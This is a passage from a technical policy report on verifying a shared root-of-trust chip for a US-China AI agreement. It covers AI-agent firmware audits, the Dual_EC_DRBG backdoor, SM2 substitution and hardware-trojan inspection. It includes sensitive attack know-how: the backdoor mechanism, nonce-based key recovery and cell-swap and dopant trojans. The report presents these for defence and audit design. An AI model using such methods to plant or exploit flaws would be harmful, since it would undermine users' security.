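2. Auditor agents, one for each source file, look for flaws and search other files where they need to.
3. Another agent merges reports that share a cause.
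4. A reviewer agent, instructed to be sceptical, rejects reports that the code does not support.
5. A further agent tries to write a test that triggers each remaining flaw in the project's own test system. A separate check refuses to count a test as verified if the agent changed anything other than test code.
6. The reviewer agent examines each report again, together with the test and its output.

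MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir on six targets in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, firmware for chips that check a server's other components. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs.

| Target | Lines of code | Confirmed findings | Scans | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra: runtime firmware | 12,500 | 37 | 9, with three models | $8 to $180 |
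| Caliptra: control-unit ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 9 | 1 | $114 |
| Caliptra: component identity code | 14,300 | 0 | 1 | $39 |
| OpenTitan: ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 3 | 1 | $47 |
| OpenTitan: Earl Grey top-level RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 1 | $146 |
| OpenPRoT: platform services | 7,800 | 10 | 1 | $60 |

Only eight of the 64 security-relevant bugs are in OpenTitan. Its maintainers confirmed every finding that Mjolnir left open, and seven of the eight came with a working test. Some of the eight may not be exploitable on their own, because the definition of a security-relevant bug includes missing precautions that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects have fixed the flaws. In existing chips, the creator can fix only the flaws in ROM_EXT.

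The 37 findings in Caliptra's runtime firmware include repeats, because different scans could report the same bug. Caliptra is also the only project on which MacDonald and colleagues measured how much Mjolnir misses. They collected 34 security bugs that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the AI models' training data ended, and ran Mjolnir on the older code. It found 10 of the 34 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The best single agent without the pipeline found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. Flash's auditor agents had spotted 18 of the bugs, but the reviewer agent rejected eight of them.

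Repeated scans also found different issues. In five scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with the same model, Mjolnir reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and three appeared in all five. Nobody has published comparable figures for OpenTitan. Each OpenTitan target was scanned only once, so it is unclear how many more bugs a second scan would find.

Auditing is getting cheaper. The two OpenTitan scans cost less than $200 together, and three projects already use Mjolnir, which checked more than 800 of their proposed code changes in four months. The tool can also run on open-weight models on a government's own computers, so an agency could search for flaws without telling a foreign company what it had found. But the results also show that many bugs remain in designs that experts have reviewed for years and that companies already sell. The better model missed half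 of the known bugs, so a clean scan would be weak evidence that a design was sound.

When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one of them gave less weight to missing precautions that were not exploitable by themselves. To agree on whether the chip has flaws, American and Chinese reviewers would first need to agree on what counts as one.

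### Weaknesses planted on purpose

Simulation and formal proof compare a design with its specification. If somebody has planted the weakness in the specification, a perfect implementation will pass. This happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2006. The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, both printed in the standard. From a secret state *s*, it calculates a new state and an output:

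    new state:  s' = x(s·P)
    output:     r  = x(s'·Q), without its first 16 bits

Here x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. If whoever chose P and Q knows a number *d* such that P = d·Q, they can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover the point s'·Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives s'·P, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next state. From then on, they can predict every output. Anyone who has only P and Q would have to calculate *d* from them, which no known method can do in practice.

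The standard discouraged users from choosing points other than those supplied and barred products that used other points from an important government certification, according to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014), part of a website by cryptographers who investigated the affair. Project Bullrun also documents a March 2007 change that made the back door easier to exploit.

Publication did help. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed publicly that the points could conceal a back door. That November, *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Schneier, 2007) advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. But nobody could tell from the standard whether anyone held *d*. Stronger evidence of intent came years later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) concludes that these documents indicated a systematic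 effort by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

Experts can also miss a serious flaw that nobody is known to have planted. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had advanced after 18 months of evaluation. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, had found in about 60 hours with occasional guidance from one researcher, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack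 and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack on HAWK combined well-known tools more thoroughly than earlier reviewers had, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. OpenTitan does not use HAWK, but the case weakens any argument that a design must be safe because many experts have looked at it. If such a flaw turned up in a chip proposed by one government, the other could not be sure whether the designers had known about it.

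Aarne and Petrie propose that designers justify each choice in writing. A reviewer could then ask why the designer preferred one option to the alternatives, and could more easily spot a choice that nobody could defend. This would have worked well against Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designers could have cleared themselves only by showing how they had picked the points, ideally through a procedure that others could repeat and that left nobody knowing *d*. The two governments could apply the same rule to the constants that a manufacturer generates for each OpenTitan product, for instance by each supplying half of the random input.

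Written justifications for design choices offer less protection against weaknesses caused by omissions, since nobody writes a justification for a missing check. They also do little against a flaw like HAWK's, where an honest designer could have defended every choice.

### Why a government might stay silent

A government that finds a flaw need not report it. Suppose Chinese auditors discover a way for whoever holds the chip to forge its reports. If they tell the Americans, both sides can fix the flaw. If they keep quiet, China can forge reports from its own servers until the Americans notice. A government would also be tempted to keep quiet about a flaw that leaks secrets, because it could use the flaw when verifying the other side, although its own data centres would remain exposed to the same leak.

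The temptation to keep a flaw secret depends partly on how likely the other side is to find it. In the Mjolnir results, scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with three AI models left 44 distinct issues open, 36 of which were each found by only one model. A government that found a flaw in one scan could reasonably expect its rival's next scan to miss it. Cheap, repeated scans by both sides would make that advantage shorter-lived, though a government with a stronger model would keep some of it.

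People who know about a weakness have stayed quiet before. Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, knew of the Dual_EC_DRBG back door by 2005 and applied for patents on exploiting and avoiding it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the NSA also knew by then, and Certicom never drew public attention to the problem. The patent application became public in July 2006, more than a year before the warnings that attracted notice.

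Even responsible disclosure can give one government a head start. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and gave the US government advance copies of its research before publishing. This did no harm because HAWK was not in use. If HAWK had protected a shared verification chip, the United States might have learned of the weakness before China did.

Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. A state gains by exposing a rival's cheating, but it may lose by exposing a flaw that it could use itself. A joint body could require its members to report flaws, but it would find it hard to prove that a government had known of a flaw and not reported it. Even honest reporting is risky if the flaw is in the ROM or the RTL, because it gives the other side a working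 attack on every installed chip, and replacing those chips could take years.

### Compilers and design software

Auditors read source code, but the chip runs machine code compiled from it, so a dishonest builder could publish clean source and ship different machine code. Reproducible builds let each government check for this. The developers fix every setting and the exact version of every tool, so that the same source always produces the same machine code, bit for bit. Each government can then compile the firmware itself and compare its hash with the one the chip reports. MacDonald and colleagues use Nix, a system for fixing tool versions, to make their own test builds repeatable.

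Matching results do not help if both governments used the same corrupted compiler. Such a compiler could add a back door to the boot code it compiles and add the corruption to new versions of itself, even though its own source looks clean. To detect this, a government can compile the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile that source again. If the tools are uncorrupted and the build is reproducible, the final program should match the original compiler exactly.

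Chip design has a similar weakness, because software turns the RTL into a list of logic gates and then into a layout. A second tool from a different supplier can check that the gates still do what the RTL describes. The Ibex proof offers a partial model, since a commercial toolchain and an open-source one have both reached the same result. The open-source model checker can also produce a certificate for each proof, which other software can verify, so auditors do not have to trust the checker. They still have to trust the program that translates the Sail specification, which Ploix and colleagues called early and experimental in 2025. Both toolchains use this program in nearly the same form, so an error in it could make both results wrong.

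The two governments would find the layout hardest to reproduce, because both would need the fab's confidential files and the same design software.

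## China's investment in RISC-V and its requirements for security chips

A joint audit would need Chinese engineers who know RISC-V well, and China has many. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, has more than 600 researchers working on RISC-V hardware and another 400 on software, according to its *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026). Chinese companies sell RISC-V processors for products ranging from car headlights to servers. But little of the published work concerns roots of trust. A Chinese version of OpenTitan would also probably need different cryptography, starting with the ROM.

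### Open cores and shipment figures

The academy's best-known RISC-V project is XiangShan, a family of fast processor cores whose design files anyone can download. The academy reports a score of 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, a standard speed test. Bao Yungang, a deputy director at one of its institutes, calls XiangShan the most powerful open-source RISC-V processor in the world. According to Eastmoney's *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, XiangShan's developers announced a version that scores 22 points per gigahertz at a summit in Shenzhen in October 2026 and said they had begun work on one that should reach 26.

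The summit's main new product was the V100, a server chip from the Hangzhou company SpacemiT and the XiangShan team. *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (Ji, 2026) describes it as the first general-purpose chip to meet the full set of RISC-V server specifications. SpacemiT's chief executive, Chen Zhijian, said development took about three years. According to Eastmoney, the chip has six XiangShan cores and 40 that SpacemiT developed itself, so most of its cores come from a company rather than the public project.

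Alibaba announced at the same event that shipments of its Xuantie chips had passed six billion. Alibaba mainly sells processor designs to other chip companies, so the figure probably includes every chip with a Xuantie core that its customers have shipped over several years. Most of these are probably cheap controllers, since early RISC-V chips went into household appliances, sensors and industrial equipment.

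Estimates of China's share of the world RISC-V market vary. Shi Huikang, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), said China accounted for more than half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2024, according to *Accelerate Transformation to Drive Scale Applications of RISC-V Chips*. *中国RISC-V，百花齐放* (2026), published by the technology site TMTPost, puts China's total at more than three billion chips a year and says this is half the world total. But it also cites a market research estimate of 6.9 billion chips worldwide in 2025, which would make China's share about 43%. China is RISC-V's largest market on any of these figures.

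### The five-year plan and the missing guidance

*China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say* (Pan and Goh, Reuters, March 2025) reported that eight government bodies were drafting the first national guidance on RISC-V. Two anonymous sources said it could appear that month. In August, *RISC-V and China's Full Throttle* (Millennium Post, 2025) still described the guidelines as a plan. No issued text has surfaced since, in Chinese or English. The agencies may have dropped the idea or circulated a document without publishing it.

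China's industrial planning for 2026–2030 includes RISC-V. In April 2026 a vice minister at MIIT, Xiong Jijun, listed faster industrial use of RISC-V among the priorities for the period, according to *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities*. On 15 September, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published their five-year plan for electronics manufacturing. The plan calls for advancing the "research, development and industrialisation" of RISC-V, directly after a call for wider use of Chinese operating systems, according to Xinhua's *我们的“十五五”丨未来五年，电子信息产业靠什么升级* (2026).

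That clause sets no target or date and does not mention security chips. It is a small part of a plan with 17 tasks, and the plan's methods include replacing foreign products with domestic ones, according to Legal Daily's *两部门印发《电子信息制造业发展“十五五”规划》* (2026). The plan is good evidence that Beijing wants more RISC-V chips, but it does not show whether Beijing would want to share one with Washington.

### From server chips to a small controller

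A verification chip needs a simple processor that auditors can check completely, but XiangShan is complex. It gets its speed by working on many instructions at once and predicting which will come next. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in its memory caches. Researchers have used such traces to read secrets from other fast processors. Ibex, the small core in OpenTitan, is much simpler and executes its instructions in order.

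XiangShan's source code would also be harder to audit. Its engineers write in Chisel, a high-level language that a program converts into an ordinary circuit description. An auditor must either read the converted code, which is much harder to follow, or trust the converter. The project's main value to a shared root of trust is therefore its team's experience in publishing and testing a large open design.

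According to TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* (2026), version 1.0 of the RISC-V server platform specification, published in June 2026, covers secure boot. It also requires a hardware source of random numbers that software can read through a standard instruction set extension. This standardises how software reads the numbers, but a manufacturer could still rig the source.

China's small controllers are closer to what a verification chip needs. TMTPost reports that the ESP32-C6, from the Shanghai company Espressif, was the first RISC-V chip to earn PSA Level 2, a security certificate for connected devices. For this certificate, an independent laboratory tests the chip, mainly against software attacks. A higher PSA level covers physical attacks, such as fault injection.

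Car chips must also pass demanding tests, though mostly for reliability. Hunan Daily's *湖南造RISC-V车规芯片量产上车* (2026) reports that the M100, a RISC-V controller from Hunan Zijing Semiconductor, passed the car industry's standard reliability tests in July 2026 and is now in mass production. The company says it has shipped more than ten million car chips in total. This shows that Chinese firms can make small RISC-V controllers in large numbers and to a consistent quality, but not that the chips could protect a secret from their owner.

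China's open-source security work includes Penglai, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that isolates sensitive programs on a RISC-V processor and can attest to them. Penglai relies on a root of trust beneath it, which is the part OpenTitan supplies.

There is little public sign of Chinese work on OpenTitan itself. The electronics site elecfans, in *RISC V 开源芯片项目*, introduces the design to Chinese engineers as a Google-led project. No Chinese company appears to have announced a chip derived from it, and no Chinese project of similar scope is well known. This is weak evidence that no such chip or project exists, because makers of security chips seldom describe their chips' internal design and OpenTitan's licence lets a company keep its changes secret.

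### The ShangMi algorithms

OpenTitan's cryptography is mostly American, but a chip for Chinese government use would probably have to support the ShangMi algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. All three are public, and the International Organization for Standardization has included them in its standards, so American auditors could study them without Chinese help.

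SM2 is a close relative of ECDSA, the signature scheme that Earl Grey uses. Both work with points on an elliptic curve. The signer has a private key *d*, takes a hash *e* of the message and picks a new secret number *k* for each signature. *G* is a fixed point on the curve, *n* is the number of distinct multiples of *G*, and x( ) is the horizontal coordinate, as before. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*:

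    ECDSA:  r = x(k·G) mod n          s = (e + r·d) / k        mod n
    SM2:    r = e + x(k·G) mod n      s = (k − r·d) / (1 + d)  mod n

Division here means multiplying by the inverse modulo *n*. SM2 shares ECDSA's weakness: anyone who learns *k* for one signature can rearrange the second equation to get the private key:

    d = (k − s) / (r + s)  mod n

A Chinese version would therefore depend just as heavily on the closed noise source.

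ECDSA hashes only the message, while standard SM2 first hashes the signer's identity, the curve's constants and the public key, then hashes that result together with the message. Boot code that hashes firmware and passes the result to a signature checker would need an extra step for SM2, and both governments would have to agree on the identity string.

Each side might also ask how the other chose its elliptic curve, because neither the American nor the Chinese standard fully explains where its constants came from. Nobody has shown a back door in either curve, but after Dual_EC_DRBG an auditor could reasonably object to unexplained constants.

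### What would change inside the chip

The amount of work depends on how much of the cryptography has to be Chinese. The table assumes a strict reading, in which every algorithm that protects a key, a signature or firmware must come from the ShangMi set.

| Task | Earl Grey's present method | Chinese replacement | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the first updatable firmware | ECDSA on the P-256 curve | SM2 | New signature code in the ROM |
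| Measuring firmware | SHA-256 | SM3 | New hash circuit, or slower software |
| Deriving keys and checking the ROM | KMAC, based on SHA-3 | A keyed function based on SM3 | New circuit connected to the key manager |
| Encrypting data | AES | SM4 | New encryption circuit |
| Signing attestations | ECDSA on P-256 | SM2 | New signing code and certificate formats |

Signatures are easier to adapt because SM2 uses a 256-bit curve, as P-256 does. Engineers could write a new program for OTBN, the signature accelerator, without changing its circuits. However, the boot check is in ROM, so no update could convert existing Earl Grey chips to SM2.

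Earl Grey 2's extra boot signature, which is meant to resist quantum computers, poses another problem. It is built from a hash function that engineers could replace with SM3, but the new variant would be little tested. China may also choose different algorithms altogether. In February 2025, its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards opened an international call for quantum-resistant designs, separate from the American selection process.

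Key derivation would probably take the most work. The KMAC circuit handles the chip's root secrets, so OpenTitan's engineers protected it with masking, which splits each secret into random pieces and computes on them separately so that the chip's power use reveals much less about the secret. SHA-3 suits masking because it consists entirely of bitwise operations. SM3 mixes bitwise operations with ordinary addition, so a masked circuit has to convert the pieces back and forth between forms suited to each. These conversions take more logic and give designers more chances to make a mistake that leaks the secret.

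SM4 is a better fit because its one non-linear step, a table that replaces each byte with another, uses the same kind of arithmetic as the table in AES. Engineers could reuse much of OpenTitan's masking method, though a laboratory would still need to measure the new circuit for leaks.

Under a looser reading of the requirements, key derivation would stay the same, since the derived keys never leave the chip and no outsider sees the method. Only the signatures, firmware hashes and external encryption would change. This would save a lot of work, but the Chinese authorities would have to accept that every key is derived using an American hash standard.

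### What happens to the earlier checks

The proof of the Ibex core would survive most of these changes, because the replaced circuits are outside the processor.

Testing of the replaced circuits would have to start again. OpenTitan reports more than 40,000 test runs in its nightly testing, many of which compare one circuit with a software model of the algorithm it should compute. Each new circuit would need a new model, new tests and enough runs to exercise its unusual cases. The whole chip would also need retesting, because the key manager, the ROM checker and the life-cycle controls all depend on KMAC.

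The governments would learn little about the new parts from Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory attacks, so a laboratory would have to attack finished samples of the new version. Repeating the search for ordinary coding mistakes would be cheaper. At the prices MacDonald and colleagues paid, AI agents could rescan the boot firmware and the top-level RTL for a few hundred dollars.

The governments could limit this extra work by agreeing on one design that includes both sets of algorithms. The chip would sign each report with both ECDSA and SM2, and each government could check the signature it preferred or require both. If it required both, a mathematical break of one scheme would not be enough to forge a report.

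A single design would also mean one set of RTL to audit and one reference to compare with finished chips. But the design would be larger, and Earl Grey's ROM has only 32 kilobytes for all its code. The ROM would have to require both signatures on firmware at boot, because if it accepted either one, an attacker could choose the weaker scheme. A second signature would not protect against a factory that copies the secrets behind both keys.

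### Domestic certification and domestic keys

OpenTitan's developers designed it for American and international certification. lowRISC names FIPS (the American government's standards for cryptographic equipment), NIST and Common Criteria, but no Chinese scheme. China is not part of the agreement under which some 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, so a Chinese agency could read a foreign laboratory's report but would not have to accept it.

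China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, divides cryptography into three classes. "Core" and "ordinary" cryptography protect state secrets, and the government controls both tightly. "Commercial" cryptography protects information that is not a state secret, and includes the published ShangMi algorithms. China has its own test criteria for commercial security chips, which cover the algorithms, the random numbers and resistance to attack. To test a chip, an approved laboratory would need samples and detailed documents. The laboratory could download the RTL of an open design, but the fab and the suppliers of the analogue circuits would also have to give it access to their files.

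The classes affect where the chip could be used. In a commercial data centre, a certified ShangMi chip would probably satisfy the rules. In a military one, officials might treat the monitored data as a state secret and demand unpublished Chinese cryptography, which American auditors could not check. An agreement could avoid this conflict by limiting the verification chip to signing the agreed figures and using separate Chinese equipment to protect the data.

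Using domestic keys is technically simpler, since a manufacturer can already load a customer's boot keys into Earl Grey. A Chinese certificate authority could then certify each chip, so China would not need a foreign signature. However, the American agency would rely on that authority to identify the keys of genuine chips, unless the two governments recorded the keys together at installation.

### Two suites in one standard

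RISC-V's cryptography extensions already support both countries' algorithms. An extension is an optional group of instructions that a designer can add to the basic set. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, approved the first cryptography extension in 2021. It defines one suite, Zkn, for the American algorithms AES and SHA-2, and another, Zks, for the Chinese algorithms SM3 and SM4. Both suites include the same general instructions for rearranging bits. A later extension for processors that handle many values at once is divided the same way.

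A chip can implement either suite, both or neither and still conform to the standard, so neither country's engineers had to give up their own algorithms or adopt the other's. RVA23, the common baseline for recent high-performance RISC-V processors, lists the newer suites as "localized" options, a category for features whose use differs between jurisdictions. Software can detect which suites a chip has and choose accordingly.

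This small compromise works, but it covers only hashing and encryption, because signature schemes such as ECDSA and SM2 use general arithmetic and have no special instructions. Two chips can also conform to the same standard without having a hash algorithm in common. A treaty chip would need a stricter rule that makes both suites compulsory.

OpenTitan does its cryptography mainly in separate circuits, so it currently gains nothing from these instructions. Engineers could add the two SM3 instructions to Ibex and hash firmware in software, without building a new circuit. Firmware is not secret, so leakage through power use would matter little. The official specification used in the Ibex proof already defines the SM3 instructions, and auditors could extend the proof to cover them. This method would not suit key derivation, because OpenTitan keeps those secrets where software cannot reach them.

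### Shared technology or independence

Chinese companies often present RISC-V as an international project. Shen (2026), in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*, quotes Qi Xiaoning, a vice-president of Alibaba, as saying that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were building "one unified ecosystem". Ji provides some evidence for this, reporting that Chinese institutions and companies regularly send their changes to Linux and other international software projects, as SpacemiT has done with its work on the V100.

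Official documents put more weight on independence. Beijing's city plan for 2026–2030 lists RISC-V under technological self-reliance, according to Eastmoney's *北京：加快建设第五代精简指令集架构(RISC-V)、芯粒、光电量电融合等创新平台* (2026). An earlier national plan, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in translation as *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry*, calls for replacing more imported semiconductors with domestic ones. CSET describes the aim as a supply chain that export controls cannot hurt. Commercial buyers also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Hunan Zijing chose RISC-V partly because of high licence fees and uncertain supply from Arm, the British company whose designs dominate car chips.

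The two motives are compatible. Huxiu's *英伟达CPU压境，中国RISC-V迎战* (2026) recounts an argument by Dai Weimin, founder of the Chinese chip-design company VeriSilicon. Intel's instruction set has plenty of software, but foreigners control it. Companies can license and adapt Arm's instruction set, but Arm still defines it. A private Chinese instruction set would be independent but would attract little software. Dai thinks that only RISC-V could give China both independence and plenty of software. On this view, China needs other countries to keep using RISC-V because their programmers help write its software.

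In January 2026, China's committee for integrated-circuit standards invited proposals for RISC-V standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The committee wanted to translate the international base standard and write "independent" Chinese extensions, for example for high-performance computing. Extensions can already cause problems. Meng Jianyi, chief scientist at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, told the Shenzhen summit that the variety of optional features had fragmented the software. A root of trust could avoid most of this fragmentation by using only the base instructions and a few internationally approved extensions.

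China's growing independence both helps and hinders a shared verification chip. The proposal needs China to be able to audit and change the design and eventually make the chip, and investment in RISC-V helps with all three. But the same skills would let China build its own root of trust and keep the design secret. Such a chip would ease Chinese fears of spying but not American fears of forgery, and it would not help China check American servers.

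Because OpenTitan's backers are American, British and Taiwanese, Beijing might also regard it as the kind of foreign technology it wants to replace. Officials could decide that a Chinese root of trust with ShangMi algorithms fits national policy better, even if it takes longer to build. If they published its RTL and boot code, American auditors could examine it much as Chinese auditors could examine OpenTitan. Otherwise, the two countries' chips might share only an instruction set.

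## Making the chip in two countries and checking the result

If the two governments agree on one set of RTL files and each has the chip made in its own country, the American agency has to verify that the chips in Chinese servers match the files, and its Chinese counterpart has to do the same in American data centres. Reading the code cannot confirm this, because the files pass through several companies before they become a chip, and an inspector may be unable to detect a change made at one of those steps.

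### From RTL to a finished chip

Synthesis software first translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, using only gates from the chosen fab's cell library. Layout software then places every gate, draws the wires, and fits in the memories and analogue blocks. The layout file goes to a mask shop, which makes the masks, patterned plates through which the fab projects each layer onto silicon.

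The fab builds many copies of the chip at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It implants dopants, traces of other elements that determine how each spot of silicon conducts. A test house then checks the copies, and a packaging firm cuts up the wafer and mounts the working chips. Provisioning usually comes last.

| Step | Who could alter the result | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | The design team, or the supplier of its software | A netlist that does not match the RTL |
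| Layout | The design team, a supplier of closed blocks, or anyone who intercepts the file on its way to the fab | A layout that does not match the netlist, except in closed blocks, which have no public reference |
| Masks | The mask shop or a fab employee | The same change in every chip made with those masks |
| Wafers | The fab | Possibly only a change in doping, and possibly on only a few wafers |
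| Testing and packaging | The test house or the packaging firm | A substituted or additional chip inside the package |
| Provisioning | Whoever runs the key-loading equipment | None on the chip |

A trojan is more dangerous when the parties responsible for different steps collude. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate this threat from 0 to 10 in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, where 10 means that the designer, the integrator (who combines parts from different suppliers) and the manufacturer all take part. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They consider the designer more dangerous because designers know which rare inputs would make a good trigger, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry that inspectors might notice.

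An open design changes this ranking because auditors from both countries can check the designer's work, and a dishonest fab can study the RTL to pick an equally rare trigger.

### Why two fabs make different chips

American-made and Chinese-made versions of the chip would look different everywhere under a microscope, so an inspector cannot check them simply by looking for differences. Each fab has its own cell library, so the same gate has a different size and shape in each. One library may have a single cell for a function that takes three cells in another. Synthesis software also uses larger, faster versions of a gate where a signal would otherwise arrive late, and the process affects which signals those are. Placement software searches a vast number of possible cell arrangements for a good one, so even a small change in its settings can move cells across the chip.

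Inspectors therefore have to compare each chip with its own layout, and that layout with the shared RTL. This takes three comparisons:

1. An equivalence checker proves that the netlist computes the same functions as the RTL.
2. A second program extracts the transistors and wires from the layout file and confirms that they form the netlist.
3. Someone takes images of a finished chip and compares them with the layout.

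Chip companies routinely make the first two comparisons on their own designs. A foreign government could repeat them on its own computers, but only if the fab gave it the fab's cell library and the complete layout. Without those files, inspectors would have to work out the circuit from images alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its hardware code as an open research problem. Inspectors who have the layout only need to check that the images match it.

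### Finding altered cells with an electron microscope

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the third comparison on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) processes. Smaller numbers mean newer, denser processes. Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the physical chips.

The team could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files to differ from them, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each file received ten changes at random positions. Four imitated a fab adding a logic cell in an empty space, and six imitated a fab replacing one cell with another. The rest of the team searched for the changes without knowing where they were.

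The researchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the layout, cropped out each cell and compared it with other cells of the same type. The comparison found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

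Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They identified each type of cell by its vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots from the back. To remove noise, they combined up to 50 examples of each type, then scored pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions:

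    score = 1 − (matched vias / all vias in the two cells)

If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the vias cannot distinguish the cells. Dorschel and colleagues then used the via patterns to search for the replaced cells again.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
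| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found in 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found in 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found in 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells in 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

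The newer method missed nothing, but bright flaws in the 65 nm images caused thousands of false alarms. Because a person has to look at every flagged cell, the older method would be better for that chip.

However, a real attacker would choose cells that look alike rather than pick at random. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that scored 0 in the 28 nm library, and one such pair in each of the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.03. Most of the look-alikes are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. A sharper image of the same layer would not help, because the vias are in the same places.

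They then designed a trojan for the Ibex core. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm layout, or three in a 65 nm layout, made the core run every program with the highest privileges. Any program could then read protected keys and bypass secure boot. The swaps did not require moving any wires. The formal proof of Ibex would still succeed, because the RTL had not changed.

Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture the altered cores, and a tester could easily find this trojan by other means, such as running a program that tried to read forbidden memory. A trojan that waited for a secret trigger could pass such tests, but it would need more altered cells. In Earl Grey, an attacker would also have to alter both lockstep copies of the core to avoid setting off the mismatch alarm.

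Designers can also avoid using look-alike cells. Dorschel and colleagues told the synthesis software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell that belonged there. The two governments could require every participating fab's library to pass a test for look-alike cells before layout began.

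Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room to add cells. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, hardened layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers, and reports that even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. Hardening makes an attack more difficult, but inspectors would still have to examine the chips.

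### Trojans in the doping

Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one library cell for another. They consider practical defence impossible against a fab with unrestricted freedom, and a fab controlled by a cheating government could have nearly that much freedom.

Such a fab could leave every cell and wire in place and change only the dopants, as *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed. A transistor works because neighbouring regions of silicon contain different types of dopant. If the fab implants the wrong type in certain regions, a gate's output can stick permanently at 0 or 1, while the metal and the outlines of the transistors look the same as before.

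One target was a random number generator that encrypts a changing 128-bit value with a secret 128-bit key. The trojan fixes the whole key and 96 bits of the value, so only 32 of the 256 bits remain unpredictable. The encrypted output still looks random, but an attacker who knows the fixed bits needs to try only about four billion possibilities, which takes a few seconds according to slides from Summer School Croatia (2022).

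A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that inspectors can see such changes. They removed all the metal layers from a test chip, leaving the contacts that touch the silicon. Under an electron beam, regions with different dopants build up charge differently and appear lighter or darker. They could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

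This inspection can require up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be extremely costly to produce uniformly good dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip. Inspectors could save work by examining only the most sensitive circuits, such as the random number generator, the key manager and the life-cycle controls. Even then, they would need to know what doping to expect, but Earl Grey's noise source is one of its closed blocks.

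### Infrared inspection and the Baochip-1x

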